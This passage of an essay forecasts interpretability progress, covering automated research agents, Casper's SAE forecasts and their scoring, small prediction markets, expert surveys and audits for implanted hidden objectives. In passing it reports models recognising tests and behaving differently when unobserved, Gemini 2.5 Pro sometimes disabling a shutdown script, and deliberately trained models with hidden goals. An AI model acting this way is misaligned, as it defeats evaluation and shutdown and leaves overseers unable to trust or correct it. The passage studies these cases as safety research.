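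Agents that scored higher on a general index of AI ability also tended to score higher here, so as AI systems become more capable in general, they may also get better at this kind of work. That would help interpretability tools keep pace with new models, since each generation of models would also be better at the research.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked language model agents to explain what each component did in 84 small transformers whose workings the researchers already knew. The best agent chose the correct label from five possible roles for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common label. The best score for describing components in words was lower, at 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses but tested them badly, with incomplete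 plans or faulty code.

These circuits had about two components on average, so the task was far easier than explaining a coding agent. In a case study on a natural model with 8 billion weights, one agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a circuit for addition. Other researchers had already located that circuit and published an analysis of it, so some of the agent's answer may have come from its training data.

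### Research without a score

The strongest evidence against rapid automation comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Those researchers then graded the results.

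The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6.

In one failure especially relevant to interpretability, the agent had to design a detector that warns when a model's new data differ from the data it was built for. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Someone who declares a model free of deception after a narrow search makes the same error.

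Both agents began with reasonable hypotheses, abandoned them after small or artificial tests, and didn't start again. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers weren't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget left. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions, although it used up its budget early.

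Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model. The grades were low enough that a somewhat kinder reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too. But the result describes the models of mid-2026, and a forecaster should expect it to go out of date quickly.

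### Why interpretability often lacks a score

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, offer an explanation for why these results differ. They distinguish crisp research tasks, where people can check success and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. An agent with a crisp task can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that raise the score, and developers can use the same score to train better agents. Training an agent to satisfy human judges on a fuzzy task may teach it to make mistakes the judges don't notice.

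Capabilities research has a clear measure of success more often than safety research does. Developers can evaluate a coding model by counting how many of its programs pass their tests, but researchers trying to explain how that model works usually have no ground truth to check their explanation against.

Comparing an agent's explanations with those of human experts can be misleading. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on six published circuit analyses, and their agent seemed competitive with the experts. But one of the analyses had described a component as attending to the previous word-piece, and when they checked the component on 150 new texts, it attended most strongly to that piece only 42% of the time. An agent that copied the published label would have received credit for a doubtful answer. The model behind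 the agent also seemed to have memorized at least one of the published analyses.

Researchers can create benchmarks by planting problems or building networks with known circuits, as Khan and colleagues did. Agents will probably make rapid progress on such benchmarks, but that progress may not carry over to real models, as the SAE experiment showed. Using a variety of benchmarks seems to help. When Chen and colleagues let their agents optimize a single benchmark, the gains did not generalize, whereas gains on several different benchmarks did. The appearance of a varied set of interpretability benchmarks with known answers would therefore be a reason to forecast faster progress.

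Checking automated explanations may become the slowest step. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of them, perhaps 5%. For the SAE that Tan and colleagues used, that would be about 6,550 features. At five minutes per feature, one person would need about 14 working weeks to review this sample for one layer of one model.

### What automation does to the two speeds

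Suppose 60% of interpretability work is crisp and agents do this part ten times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The work then takes 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 of the original time, so research goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if the crisp part took no time at all, research would go only 2.5 times faster. If the tools also improve 2.2 times faster, their doubling time falls from 8 months to about 3.7, and they begin to catch up with the frontier.

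But agents can speed up work on capabilities too. If 80% of that work is crisp, the same arithmetic makes it about 3.6 times faster. In the original example, frontier models doubled in scale about 1.5 times for every doubling in the tools. If their progress sped up in proportion, they would double about 2.5 times for every doubling in the tools, which would fall behind faster even though interpretability research had more than doubled its pace. The percentages are invented, and frontier scale would probably speed up less than this, because building more computing power takes chips and money as well as ideas. Still, a forecast that AI will accelerate interpretability is incomplete without a forecast of what else it will accelerate.

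Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to keep improving, but possibly more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could test an idea in half an hour, but some serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

Nanda made an exception to his doubts about highly reliable safeguards for a future in which large numbers of AGIs do the research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He called the equivalent of thousands of years of work by brilliant interpretability researchers "a crazy anomaly that I can't reason well about", and thought it reasonably likely to happen before AI greatly surpasses people. These AGIs might inspect every feature of an SAE in detail, or they might decide that other safety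 research is a better use of their time.

A forecaster in the same position can at least say in advance when to stop relying on an estimate based on past trends. One possible point is when an agent answers an unpublished interpretability question well enough for the original authors to accept its paper. The record of human research is still some guide to the pace until then, but afterwards a doubling time measured in 2026 would be of little use for predicting the following two years.

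## How well researchers forecast, and how the skill is learned

A forecaster has to decide which past cases are comparable, which curve to extend and how much an impossibility argument rules out. Scoring past forecasts can show how far to trust these judgments, but interpretability has few to score. Most predictions about the field had no date or number, and those that did usually came from one person or a handful of traders.

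### Ten forecasts about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on SAEs might report, with a reason for each. The paper came out later that month, and he judged the outcomes himself. The table shortens his wording, but the market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* preserves it.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
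|---|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates the features and find it coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Changing hand-picked features changes the output | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats LoRA and similar methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| With the SAE in place, the model loses abilities that the SAE's training data lacked | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
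| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a flaw that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Using the SAE to flag unusual inputs | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Editing arbitrary behaviours, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Total | 3.74 expected | 3 | 0.2226 |

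Casper expected 3.74 of the ten things to happen on average, and three did. Dividing the total squared error by ten gives a Brier score of 0.022. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so this looks like very good forecasting.

Much of Casper's score came from easy questions. He noted at the time that earlier work had already done the three things he rated most likely. A simple rule that gave 90% to anything already in the literature and 10% to everything else would have scored 0.010, better than he did. Those percentages are easy to pick in hindsight, though, and with 80% and 20% the rule would have scored 0.040. A forecaster can also lower a Brier score, without forecasting any better, by adding questions with obvious answers. Ten more questions about things certain to happen, each forecast at 99%, would have cut Casper's score to 0.011.

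On the seven demanding forecasts alone, his score was 0.026. That is also hard to interpret, because none of the seven things happened. Someone who always answered 0% would have scored perfectly, and there were no successes for a better forecaster to distinguish from the failures.

Was Casper too generous to SAEs? His seven probabilities add up to exactly one expected success. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of no success at all was

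0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33

A more pessimistic forecaster who gave each of the seven a 2% chance would have put the chance of no success at 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87. The result therefore favours the more pessimistic forecaster by a factor of about 2.6. This is mild evidence, and probably weaker than the factor suggests, because one team's decision about what kind of paper to write affected all seven outcomes.

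Casper was also lucky. Everything he rated above 50% happened and nothing he rated below 50% did, so 0.022 is the lowest score his ten probabilities could have produced. If each probability had matched the event's true chance of happening, his score would have averaged about 0.10.

### Rating the paper and judging the result

Casper also gave the paper a score of −0.74, using the same points system that he later planned for his October list. The score rates the paper, not his forecasting. It equals the paper's three achievements minus the 3.74 he expected, so a forecaster who expected far too much would give even a good paper a terrible score. Arbitrary edits would have earned the paper 0.95 points, while the test of whether features looked coherent earned it only 0.01.

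He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. He also began to wonder whether "safety washing", publicity that makes a company look careful, explained Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety did. The score lends little support to either idea, because his own probabilities, again assuming independence, gave about a 43% chance of three or fewer successes. His stronger complaint, which doesn't depend on the score, was that the paper used hand-picked examples and didn't compare SAEs with other ways of changing a model.

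The result depends on one disputed judgment. In the discussion, a reader asked whether the paper's steering experiments counted as a practical task. Casper scored "finding and fixing a harmful behaviour" as a failure because the researchers had steered with features they had already found, instead of starting from a fixed list of changes to make, and had no baseline. But his original wording said only that the result would have to be competitive to be useful, so a more lenient judge could have scored it as a success. His Brier score would then have been 0.072, more than three times as high, and the paper would have beaten his expectations, with a rating of +0.26.

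In his October list, Casper removed this ambiguity by requiring a fair comparison with baselines in every forecast. This made the events harder to achieve, but several of his probabilities still rose. His probability of finding and fixing a harmful behaviour rose from 25% to 60% for a behaviour in the training data, and from 5% to 15% for one outside it. His probability for arbitrary edits also rose from 5% to 15%, and for detecting unusual inputs from 15% to 20%. He lowered his forecasts for fine-tuning and for removing unseen abilities, and kept his forecast for disturbances to features at 10%.

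Raising probabilities after seven failures out of seven can be reasonable. Since his earlier forecasts, Casper had seen several demonstrations he thought well of and had heard that people were working on engineering applications. He was also forecasting for three companies, though he gave each the same probabilities because he didn't know enough to distinguish between them. Still, going from 25% to 60% is a large rise, which multiplies the odds by 4.5, from 1 to 3 up to 3 to 2. To justify it, the new evidence would have to be at least 4.5 times as likely in a world where the achievement was coming as in one where it wasn't, and more than that to make up for the failures and the stricter wording.

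### Markets with very few traders

Prediction markets have a reputation for accuracy because they combine many people's knowledge and reward anyone who corrects a mistaken price. Markets on interpretability have mostly been too small for this to work well.

The market on Casper's ten things settled as "no" in June 2025. About 18 people seem to have traded in it, with a total volume of about 2,800 in play money. Its creator said he presumed fewer than eight of the things had happened, waited a few days for objections, and then settled it. This was reasonable for a play-money bet, but it left no count of how many had happened.

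The April price of 16% gives the traders a Brier score of 0.026 on this question, but it probably still overstated the chance of a "yes". That outcome required at least five of the seven demanding conditions to be met, and only about six weeks remained. With so few traders, a price that is too high can persist because nobody bothers to correct it.

Manifold's market on Nanda's 200 open problems, which settled at 14%, seems to have had about eight traders and a volume of 222. It makes a good exercise in extrapolation. By 20 July 2023, about seven months after the list came out, the online table recorded existing work on 12 problems. A forecaster who treated this as a steady rate would have expected about 30 more by the start of 2025, for a total of 42, or 21%. The actual count was 29, because the pace had dropped from 1.7 problems a month to about one.

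The forecast may have missed because some of the 12 had been worked on before the list came out, because researchers started with the easy problems, or because people stopped updating the table. The last of these would not be evidence about research, so a forecaster who wants to learn from the miss has to find out which it was.

Nanda posted a question on Metaculus, another forecasting website, about whether someone would beat the baselines on a practical task within a year using SAEs or a similar method. When Casper wrote his October list, the forecast stood at 63%. Casper, usually a critic of the field, called this surprisingly low and said he would bet on a higher number.

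A question that needs only one success can deserve a high probability even when most attempts will fail. The most likely item on his list had a 60% chance by itself. The chance that the next paper would succeed on at least one of the eight was about 87% if they were independent, and closer to 60% if they tended to succeed or fail together.

Most of the major comparisons published over the following months went against SAEs, including those by Kantamneni and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues. There are exceptions, such as a study by Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which SAEs did better at detecting personal information in text, though not when the data were only in English. One convincing exception could settle a question like Nanda's as "yes", so the 63% is not the chance that SAEs generally beat simpler methods.

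### What experts get wrong

Surveying thousands of experts avoids the problem of tiny markets but has problems of its own. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Most of the survey's 39 tasks concerned what AI systems would be able to do, though one was explaining an AI's actions in games. The results are useful here mainly for what they show about experts as forecasters.

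The researchers gave very different answers to similar questions. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and the same chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the gap of about 70 years is hard to explain. Grace and colleagues suggest that the wording may account for it, although only one of the questions included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

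Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents estimated the probability that a milestone would arrive within a given number of years, and others estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

The company with the coding agent can use this on its own staff by asking some of them how likely the probe is to pass by December 2027, and others by what date it has a 50% chance of passing. If most of the first group say 30% and most of the second say "early 2027", the staff have no settled view, and averaging the answers would hide that.

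Surveying more researchers gives a more precise estimate of their average opinion, but that opinion can still be wrong. The 2023 forecast had a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample, not to greater agreement among respondents. They also point out that their respondents are experts in AI research but not necessarily in forecasting.

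Experts' forecasts can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year over the previous six. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but such a large shift suggests that the earlier answers left out something important, probably the kind of progress that ChatGPT made obvious. But of 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later.

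Shorter-term forecasts about AI capabilities have already proved consistently too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The benchmark's questions change over time, but the institute says the final result can't be lower than 33%.

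Researchers seem to have erred in the other direction about interpretability, expecting more progress than occurred. The seven demanding things on Casper's list didn't happen, and Google DeepMind's team expected more from SAEs than it got. This is a small and unsystematic sample, but underestimating how fast frontier models grow while overestimating how fast the tools improve would distort the comparison of speeds in the previous section. A forecaster who thinks that the scale of frontier models and the scale that tools can handle both double every 7 months would expect the tools to keep pace. If the doubling times are actually 5.2 months for the models and 8 for the tools, as in the earlier example, the tools fall well behind, even though neither estimate was badly wrong.

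### Google DeepMind changes its aim

Good forecasters also revise their views by about the right amount when evidence arrives. The clearest public example in interpretability is a team that changed its whole programme.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, an account of everything a network computes. The company's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team gave this up in 2025. The team now starts with an intermediate goal that would help make AGI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are tested. It then picks a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on today's models that tracks progress towards that intermediate goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail.

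One case that influenced Google DeepMind's team came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference in activations between a prompt describing a test and one describing real use. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction from a single pair of prompts worked best, although Google DeepMind's team would have expected SAEs to help with such an abstract concept.

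The team admits to other wrong predictions. It had expected probes built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data. It had also thought that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than those that don't, a view that a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to change. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. Researchers investigated this without needing to look at the model's activations. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

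A wrong prediction is useful only if somebody checks it. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and he doubts that he learned much from it. Reconstruction improved, but the team had never decided what level of error would make an SAE useful, so no result could have given it a reason to stop. The team learned far more once it tried using SAEs for tasks, and it came to think, much as Peng and colleagues did, that SAEs are better for discovery than for detecting known concepts.

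### Was the change of mind too large?

An example shows how far those results should have moved a forecaster. Suppose someone in early 2024 gave a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that SAEs would make most of a large model's activations readable within five years. Suppose also that each of three disappointing comparisons was half as likely if SAEs were going to succeed at this as if they were going to fail. If the three results were independent, they would cut the odds to 1 to 32, or about 3%.

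But those comparisons shared models, SAEs and some researchers. If they counted as only one and a half independent results, the probability would fall to about 8%. They also tested the hope only indirectly, as Marks argued. If the hope's failure made each result only 1.3 times as likely, three independent results would lower the probability to about 10%. All of these numbers are invented, but in every version the probability falls substantially from 20% without becoming negligible.

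The better steering results in *Steering LLMs?* are another reason not to lower an estimate too far. Someone who had cut theirs to 1% in 2025 would have had to find a reason to dismiss those results.

The team's other evidence bears more directly on complete reverse-engineering. When researchers make SAEs larger, the new entries pick up concepts that were previously part of the reconstruction error. The error therefore contains more than noise, and the team sees no sign of it going away. Models also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component normally did. An agent's use of tools over many steps is also more complicated to explain than a single answer.

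The decision also depended on when results would arrive. The team wants them within about ten years and particularly values those that arrive in two to five, in case AGI comes soon. A project with a 10% chance of success by 2045 might be excellent science but a poor use of the team's time. Google DeepMind says that it can't rule out the ambitious goal and that some of the field should pursue it, but argues that one more researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. The evidence supports a moderate fall in the probability of reaching the ambitious goal, which is enough to justify that conclusion.

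Leo Gao answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares shallow methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each value gives a programmer only a little information, and the programmer can see many of them and still misunderstand the program. A proper debugger may reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also expects AGI to differ from current models, and thinks people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

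Gao compares circuits to show progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (over 1,500 channels, at 64 per head). His team's weight-sparse models now do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits passed a somewhat stricter test. But as Gao acknowledges, the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model, while his team trained its own models to be readable. The comparison therefore shows faster progress in building readable models than in interpreting ordinary ones.

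Gao thinks the field could reach an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, if researchers design good measures of interpretability and work steadily to improve on them. He also says that full understanding "might not even be possible" and defends pursuing it as a big bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded, which is consistent with thinking success is unlikely. Neither Gao nor Google DeepMind gives a probability of success, so they might both say 5% and disagree only about how many people should work on it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both, argues that each side has noticed something important and missed something.

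One critic of the pivot argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. That may be true, but people remember the curious researchers who succeeded. To estimate the chance of a breakthrough, a forecaster also needs to know how many equally curious people found nothing.

Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that sceptics overlook successes. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to build one that beat the best then available. Later discoveries about how language and vision models work internally helped people design better ones. These cases raise the base rate for interpretability leading to something useful. They are weaker evidence for a forecast about safety, because most of them made models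 more capable, and because a list of successes, like the list of great scientists, leaves out how many attempts failed.

### Getting better at it

Casper's habit of writing a reason beside each number is worth copying, because people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to the truth than they were. Google DeepMind was candid in saying it "would certainly have predicted" better steering from SAEs, but it reconstructed that forecast after the event. A written reason also shows whether someone was right by luck. An engineer at the company might give the sabotage probe a 20% chance of working because they expect further reinforcement learning to move the direction it reads. If the probe instead fails because it had learned to recognize tests rather than sabotage, the engineer gave a sensible number for the wrong reason.

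Failures need probabilities too. When people list only the things a technique might achieve, they easily forget dull outcomes such as a negative result or a paper on another subject, which was Shah's complaint about Casper's second list. The engineer could divide up all the possibilities:

| Outcome for the probe by December 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It meets every requirement | 15% |
| It catches enough sabotage but fails on false alarms, cost or the baseline | 30% |
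| It catches too little sabotage | 40% |
| Nobody completes the test | 15% |

The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so raising the hopeful one means lowering at least one other. The last row is easy to overlook, but it matters as much as the others if the question settles as "no" when there is no test.

It also helps to separate what is possible from what will happen. Casper gave most of the eight things he forecast in October a probability of 20% or less, although he wrote that nearly all of them could well be possible. A forecaster can estimate each step separately. If there is a 60% chance that a method can work, a 50% chance that someone makes a serious attempt in time given that it can, and an 80% chance that a successful team publishes a fair comparison, the probability of seeing the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%. Someone disappointed by 24% can check which of the three numbers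 they disagree with, and is less likely to raise the answer just because they want the method to work.

Somebody other than the forecaster should judge the results, since one lenient decision would have tripled Casper's score. The forecaster should score hard and easy questions separately and compare both scores with those of a simple rule chosen beforehand, such as always predicting the base rate. Beating a forecast of 50% on every question is a very low standard in a field where most ambitious attempts fail.

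All this takes many forecasts. Suppose someone's "20%" events really happen 10% of the time. For the gap to be twice the typical random error, n has to satisfy

2 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / n) = 0.1, so n = 64

That is 64 independent forecasts at 20% alone. At Casper's rate of a few per paper, collecting them would take years.

Everyday research provides answers much faster. Google DeepMind recommends that researchers exploring an idea stop after about two weeks and test it with a prediction of the form "intervention X will have effect Y". Before running an experiment, they might predict how much a probe's accuracy will drop on French text, or whether suppressing a feature will change the model's answer. A researcher who attaches probabilities to three such predictions every two weeks will have 78 scored forecasts in a year.

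Someone who becomes well calibrated about next week's experiment may still be overconfident about 2028, because the models, the baselines and the people working on the problem will have changed by then. Recording six-month and one-year forecasts alongside the short ones would show how quickly the person's accuracy falls as the forecasts reach further ahead. If their 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time at two weeks but only 60% at a year, they have good reason to move their probabilities for 2028 closer to the base rate.

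## Combining the estimates into a probability

The company with the coding agent asked about a single probe. Developers and regulators also need forecasts about whole audits, in which a team may use any method to find out what is wrong with a model:

*By 31 December 2028, will an audit that uses a frontier model's internals find at least 90% of the hidden objectives that an independent group has implanted in copies of the model, raise false alarms on at most 1% of clean copies, and find more than a black-box audit of equal cost?*

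A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues but doesn't admit to, such as favouring one country's interests when it discusses policy. If the group implants objectives in 100 copies and leaves 300 clean, the auditors have to find at least 90 of the 100 and raise at most 3 false alarms. The auditors may also use black-box methods. The rival team gets the same budget but no access to the models' internals.

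The word "independent" matters a lot. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), for example, researchers trained two models to promote an invented dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or praise the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They found features for these aims, and suppressing the features removed the behaviour completely. But they had chosen the objectives themselves and trained a separate SAE to look for each one, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know what to look for.

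### Four estimates to multiply

The most obvious route to a "yes" has four steps. The forecaster estimates the chance of each step, assuming the steps above it in the table have succeeded, then multiplies the four numbers. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Step | Middle | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some method can meet the standard on the models of 2026 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| It still works on models as large as those of 2028 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
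| It survives changes in training and architecture | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Someone builds and validates it by the deadline | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.015 |

The optimist gives every step at least an 80% chance and still gets a combined probability below 50%. The optimist's estimate for any one step is at most about three times the sceptic's, but their combined probabilities differ by a factor of 31.

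**Success on today's models.** The most relevant evidence is discouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, a black-box tool in which a second model writes many openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best black-box ones.

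Even 58% overstates how well the tool would do by the question's standard, because all 56 versions had a hidden behaviour. The benchmark therefore can't measure false alarms, and an auditor who names ten suspicions about every model would accuse every clean one. The results also show how hard it is to both meet the 90% requirement and beat the black-box team. On the easiest group of models, the best black-box tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs, which leaves little room to do better. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The groups differed only in how the researchers had trained the models, so the question should require several training methods. Otherwise the people who implant the objectives could decide the answer by their choice of method.

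Other results are more hopeful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents with an activation verbalizer outperformed baselines when auditing a deliberately misaligned model. The website Noqta gives the success rates as 12–15%, versus under 3% for the baselines. If those figures are right, the improvement is large but the method is still far from 90%. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, verbalizers also scored well above a black-box agent at describing how a retrained model's activations differed from the original's. That comparison requires a clean original, which nobody has when the problem arises in a model's main training. The question should therefore also say whether the auditors get one.

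A middle estimate of 0.5 therefore depends on two more years of work and better investigators than Haiku 4.5. A reader could reasonably think it is too high.

**Larger models.** Guide Labs predicted several measures for its 8-billion-weight model fairly well from smaller ones, but OpenAI found that larger models are harder for SAEs to describe. The verbalizers' results show no steady trend with size. Their peak success rate was higher on a model with 7 billion weights than on one with 12 billion, and higher on one with 27 billion than on one with 70 billion. Most of these models came from different developers, so size wasn't the only difference. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. That gap is a serious problem for a complete account of a model, but less so for an audit, which needs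 to find only one objective. An estimate of 0.6 seems reasonable, though 0.4 or 0.8 would be hard to refute.

**New training and architecture.** Looped models, more reinforcement learning and greater evaluation awareness could each break a method that works today. Even light retraining can be a problem. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained four models to hint at a secret word without saying it, then read them with verbalizers built for the original models. The verbalizers' descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. An auditor who reads many positions would see the word often, but would still have to recognize it as the secret. Building a new verbalizer for each retrained model would cost more than the audit, and the forecasting question limits cost. A much larger change to the model could require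 one anyway.

**Time.** This estimate is the highest of the four because it assumes that the method already works, so the remaining obstacles are mostly organizational. Researchers can implant objectives by training small add-ons rather than the whole model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, but only the developer of a closed frontier model can do this or allow others to. If the analysis takes months of expert work, as the study of Chinchilla did according to AI Frontiers, it would also be hard to fit into the budget of an ordinary black-box audit.

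### Where the public disagreement lies

Amodei, Gao, Nanda and Hendrycks haven't given probabilities for this question, but we can infer from their arguments which of the four estimates each would be most likely to dispute.

Amodei's main worry is time. He argues that a lead of one or two years over rival countries could determine whether the tools work by the time the most powerful systems arrive. He bets on success by 2035, so a negative result in 2028 wouldn't refute him.

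Gao worries most about changes in the models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he writes that many pragmatic approaches "will definitely break at some point". The deep understanding he hopes for might survive new architectures, but he wants to begin with very small models, so it might not arrive until long after 2028.

Nanda doubts the reliability of interpretability, even on a model that researchers can study without time pressure. But his standard is far stricter than this question's, so someone could accept his whole argument and still think the first step has a good chance of succeeding.

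The probability that Hendrycks's argument supports depends almost entirely on how the question is worded. If the question required the auditors to explain the mechanism behind each objective, his argument against mechanistic explanations would support a very low probability for the first two steps. But the current wording also lets them use representation engineering, which he favours.

Resolving each of these disagreements would take different evidence. A successful audit of a present model would mostly confirm what Amodei already believes, and it wouldn't resolve Gao's worry about future models.

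### Adding a scenario and an outside view

The middle estimates assume that people continue to do most of the research. If AI agents instead take over most of it, including the parts that are hard to score, the four estimates might be 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, whose product is about 0.30. The third estimate rises only a little because the agents would also be changing the models faster.

The evidence on automated research is divided, since agents do well when they have a score to improve and badly on open-ended questions. If the forecaster gives this world a 40% chance, the overall probability is

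0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.105 ≈ 0.18

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) explains that a weighted average is correct here because only one of the alternative cases will apply. The forecaster also needs to leave automation out of the original four estimates to avoid counting it twice.

Suppose a colleague ignores the four steps and looks only at the field's record. None of Casper's seven demanding forecasts about SAEs came true, so Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1) / (7 + 2) ≈ 11% for a single achievement of that kind. This question requires several things at once, so the colleague lowers the estimate to 5%.

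The two numbers are now opinions about the same event, not descriptions of alternative worlds. One way to combine them is to average their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the result back:

ln(0.183 / 0.817) ≈ −1.50 and ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ −2.94  
Average ≈ −2.22, so p = 1 / (1 + e^2.22) ≈ 0.10

Averaging makes sense when the forecasters have mostly the same evidence, and these two have read the same few studies. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from always tails to always heads. Two people each see one flip come up heads, and each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next will too. If they saw the same flip, their combined probability should still be 2/3, but if they saw different flips, there have been two heads and it should be 3/4. When forecasters have separate evidence, the combined probability should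 therefore be further from 50% than their average.

That adjustment can go badly wrong. Multiplying the odds from 0.18 and 0.05 gives about 1%. This calculation assumes that both forecasters started at 50% and used independent evidence. But both numbers are low partly because both forecasters started from the belief that ambitious projects usually fail, so multiplying the odds counts that belief twice.

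Some people prefer a plain average even for opinions about the same event. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, while averaging log-odds gives about 3.2%. For the audit, the plain average is 12% and the log-odds average is 10%. Changing the first of the four estimates from 0.5 to 0.6 would change the result about as much, so the choice between these two rules isn't worth debating at length.

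### What multiplication gets wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one route to success, and there may be others. Perhaps no method meets the standard on 2026 models, but 2028 models describe their own workings so well that they are easier to audit. A developer might also release a frontier model built to be interpretable. If such routes have a 3% chance of producing a "yes" when the main route fails, the probability of a "yes" rises from 0.105 to 0.105 + 0.895 × 0.03 ≈ 0.13.

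A more serious mistake is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had taught the forecaster nothing. Suppose that interpretability is either tractable, with an 80% chance of success at each of four steps, or stubborn, with a 20% chance at each, and that the two cases are equally likely. Looked at separately, every step has a 50% chance. Multiplying four of those gives 6%, but the true probability is

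0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21

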